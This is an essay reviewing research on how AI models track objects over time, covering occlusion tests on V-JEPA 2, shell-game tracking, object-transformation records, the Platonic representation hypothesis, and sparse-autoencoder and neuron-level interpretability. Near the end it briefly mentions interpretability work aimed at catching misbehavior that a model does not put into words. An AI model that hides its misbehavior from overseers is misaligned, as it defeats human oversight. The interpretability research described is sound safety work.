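An AI that plans has to keep track of things it can't see, such as a strawberry behind a jug. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested whether V-JEPA 2 does this. V-JEPA 2 is a video model whose encoder represents what is visible and whose predictor fills in the representation of what is hidden. Xie and Alanwar rendered scenes in which a ball moves along a row and then disappears from view. In one version the ball continues through the hidden region, and in the other it is gone.

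Let *ẑ* be the predictor's output for the hidden region, and let *z*₁ and *z*₀ be the encoder's representations of that region with and without the ball. Their measure is

*e* = (‖*ẑ* − *z*₀‖ − ‖*ẑ* − *z*₁‖) / ‖*z*₁ − *z*₀‖

where ‖ ‖ measures distance, so *e* is positive if the prediction is closer to the version with the ball. For one large version of the model, the prediction was closer to that version in 92% of scenes at the moment the ball disappeared, and in none of them 0.27 seconds later. The average value of *e* fell only from 0.014 to −0.030, however, compared with −0.094 when there had never been a ball. Some trace of the ball remained, but too little to affect the verdict. The same model kept a *stationary* hidden ball in 41% of scenes on average.

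The result depends partly on how much of the surrounding scene is visible. When Xie and Alanwar also hid 90% of it, as in the model's original training, this version kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds.

In a further experiment, the ball was put in a box and the box was closed. Over the next 3.5 seconds, a probe could still detect from the encoder whether the box contained a ball, with 91% to 100% accuracy. The same probe, applied to the predictor's output, found the ball in only 2% of scenes after half a second. An engineer could therefore correctly link the name "the ball in the box" to what the encoder represents and still get bad plans, because the model's predictions would be those for an empty box.

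This failure is easy to repair, at least on artificial scenes. After 3,000 further training steps on scenes with containers, the predictor kept the ball in 100% of cases, up from 5%. The model's score on a standard test of intuitive physics also rose, from 84.2% to 93.3%. But training without containers raised that score too, so the test is a poor guide to whether a model keeps track of hidden things.

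Slot models can fail in a way that is more dangerous for a link. When something covers an object, the object's slot can switch to a visible patch (*iSEE*, 2026). After a hand passed in front of Ruby, her slot might hold a piece of tablecloth but still have the engineer's label attached.

Video generators also make errors. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) describes a test in which a screen should pass in front of three objects and then reveal them again. One generator, Seedance 2.5, moved an oversized screen across an empty region, and three objects then appeared. Even if they looked right, nothing in the video would connect them with the originals.

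### Identical cups and divided fruit

Ruby and her atom-for-atom replica look alike, so a system can keep track of Ruby only by following where she goes. The shell game, in which someone hides a ball under one of several identical cups and shuffles them, tests the same ability. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, made videos in which no single frame reveals where the ball is. To make the task well-posed, they required that

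2*d* < Δ

where *d* is the farthest any cup moves between frames and Δ is the smallest distance between two cups. A cup in the new frame is then at most *d* from its own old position. It is at least Δ − *d*, and therefore more than *d*, from any other cup's old position. Matching each cup to the nearest old position always gives the right answer.

The models they tested in March 2026 could not do this. With three objects and five swaps, Gemini-3-Pro was right 34% of the time, and guessing would have given 33%. It had scored 80% on an older set of shell-game videos, but only 31% on those with three identical, opaque cups and at least one swap. In many of the other videos, the cups looked different from one another, were transparent, or were not moved, so the 80% score was poor evidence that the model could follow one cup among several.

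Liu and Lee then fine-tuned an open model, Molmo2, to write down the cup's path before answering, and it got over 90% right. They also proved that tracking five or more identical objects is as hard as a standard problem in complexity theory. If a widely held conjecture is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve that problem for arbitrarily long videos without writing down intermediate results. For a system like theirs, it might be best to link "Ruby" to the written path, which a person can read and compare with the video.

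Following an object's path is not enough to track it when it splits. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Tracking and Understanding Object Transformations* that existing trackers often lose an object after a change such as slicing an apple, because it looks so different. Their system searches for the missing pieces and records what happened. In *Taking Apart and Putting Together*, Gardenal, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that this system misses some early splits and fails when parts are joined, and they present a faster system that detects both.

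*Tracking Objects Through Assembly and Decomposition* (2026) defines a transformation as

*s* = (*t*, *T*_pre, *T*_post, *D*)

where *t* is the time of the change, *T*_pre and *T*_post are the sets of tracks involved before and after it, and *D* is a description in words. If a cook cuts off a strawberry's cap, *T*_pre contains one track and *T*_post contains two, for the cap and the flesh. The rebuild takes two such records, from berry to pulp and from pulp to berry.

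These records leave open whether the flesh without its cap is still the strawberry, and whether the rebuilt berry is Ruby. They are a good format for an AI whose users might disagree, because the AI can store the history once and apply each user's standard to it, whereas a single permanent label for Ruby would commit it to one answer.

### Similar concepts and shared data

Other researchers compare how people and networks relate whole concepts. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 4,442 words. Both models matched people well except on sensory and motor aspects of meaning, where GPT-4, which was also trained on images, came closer than GPT-3.5. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) derived representations from a task in which language models infer concepts from context. These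 representations predicted people's judgments and resembled patterns of human brain activity.

Such results are good evidence that a model's concept of a strawberry is close to its concept of a raspberry and far from its concept of a hammer, as it is for people. They are much weaker evidence about how the model individuates objects. A model that represented momentary stages of things rather than lasting things could produce the same results, because strawberry stages are about as similar to raspberry stages as strawberries are to raspberries.

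Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a bolder claim in 2024, the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. They argued that large networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They measured how alike two networks are by comparing their *kernels*, tables of how similarly a network represents each pair of inputs. If *f*(*x*) is a network's representation of an input *x*, the entry for inputs *x* and *y* can be the product *f*(*x*) · *f*(*y*).

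Even perfect agreement between the tables would leave the individual variables open. If *Q* is any rotation, then

*Qf*(*x*) · *Qf*(*y*) = *f*(*x*) · *f*(*y*)

so a network with a separate variable for each of two berries has the same table as one whose variables mix the two. This is the ambiguity that prevented a household robot from moving a cup without also moving the knife.

*Reality and Practice* accepts that networks are converging, but argues that the Platonic interpretation goes beyond the mathematics, which only describes relations between representations. In its alternative, based on Wittgenstein's later work, categories are useful compressions that people maintain through shared practices. In this view, the convergence reflects those practices at one point in time, and they continue to change. *The Concept of Representation in ML* uses debates about mental representation to argue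 that agreement between networks does not by itself support strong metaphysical conclusions.

Another criticism is that the networks are trained on similar data. Photographs, medical scans and satellite images all come from instruments that people designed, and they show what people chose to record. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that convergence should extend further as the data become more varied. But even all available datasets combined would reflect human instruments and interests.

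This criticism is less worrying when a user wants a strawberry on a plate, because the user means fruit as people understand it, and a network that learned human categories from human data has the concept the user needs. The danger arises if an AI later begins to learn mainly from its own experiments on plant cells. If shared data caused the earlier agreement between its concepts and ours, that agreement gives little reason to expect its new concepts to match ours.

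### Whether a network has one list of parts

To point at a concept inside a language model, an engineer needs some way of dividing up the model's activity. One popular tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that approximates each state *x* of the first as a sum

*x* ≈ Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

in which the *d*ᵢ come from a long list of *features* and only a few of the amounts *a*ᵢ differ from zero. The hope was that the list would contain the model's real concepts, perhaps including one for strawberries.

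*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders that were trained on the same model and data and differ only in their random starting values. In one case, the autoencoders had about 131,000 features for part of the language model Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features were shared between runs. The method therefore fails Hadamard's uniqueness condition, since the same model and data yielded different lists of features. A strawberry feature might be among the shared ones, but an engineer would have to train the autoencoder several times to find out.

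The size of the list also affects which features an autoencoder finds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that small autoencoders leave out information that larger ones capture. They also found that features in a large autoencoder often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. A large list might have a single entry for strawberries, for example, where a small one combined "fruit" with "red". Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers either look for better units or choose a size that suits their purpose.

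Explanations of what a network *does* with its parts may not be unique either. For example, the condition "exactly one of A and B" can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical tasks like this one, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits within a network could reproduce its behavior, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed tests of whether they matched the network's internal causes and effects. Nobody can list every candidate for a large model, so the problem might be more or less severe there.

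In 2026 several researchers returned to neurons, the network's own units, which many had abandoned because a single neuron often seems to respond to unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's activity as autoencoder features do. In October, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers had misread the classic examples of neurons that respond to unrelated things. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image network were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data.

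Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, if their positive and negative activity are counted separately. A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. In one model, keeping the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the relevant parts of each layer raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai, applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within that limit fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore have clearer parts but require longer explanations.

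These findings remove one source of disagreement, because two engineers who study the same network start with the same list of neurons. But different circuits made of those neurons could still explain the same behavior, so the findings don't refute Méloux and colleagues. A concept may also be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented related concepts.

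Researchers may not soon have a complete list of a large model's parts. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had moved away from full decomposition towards work with nearer-term safety uses, such as catching misbehavior that a model does not put into words.

### A neuron that responds to strawberries

One of Shone and Dunlap's neurons adds the word "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is easy to interpret, but it represents a name rather than either of the things with that name. A neuron for strawberries could be just as easy to interpret and still not help find Ruby.

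Suppose an engineer finds a neuron that is active exactly when a strawberry is in view. This is good evidence about when the model applies the concept of a strawberry, but persistence concerns whether a strawberry present at one time is the same one present at another. The neuron could be equally active for one strawberry on Sunday, the same strawberry on Monday, and a replica, so its activity would not distinguish a model that tracks individual strawberries from one that only recognizes the kind.

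The neuron wouldn't determine the berry's boundary either. In a vision transformer, the engineer could map the patches where it is active, but the layers pass information between patches, so a patch of plate next to the berry might activate it too. The engineer would have to choose how much activity counts as "part of the strawberry", and different thresholds could include or exclude the cap. The patches in Li and colleagues' experiments are 14 pixels wide, far too coarse to resolve the loose molecules at the surface.

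Experiments that change the berry would be more informative. An engineer could ask an AI to protect Ruby, then cut off her cap or swap her for a replica, and check which object the AI's internal variables and plans track. The AI's response to a rebuilt berry would be harder to interpret, because the AI probably never encountered one in training. A second network trained from a different random start might respond differently, and neither response would be evidence about what Ruby's owner meant.
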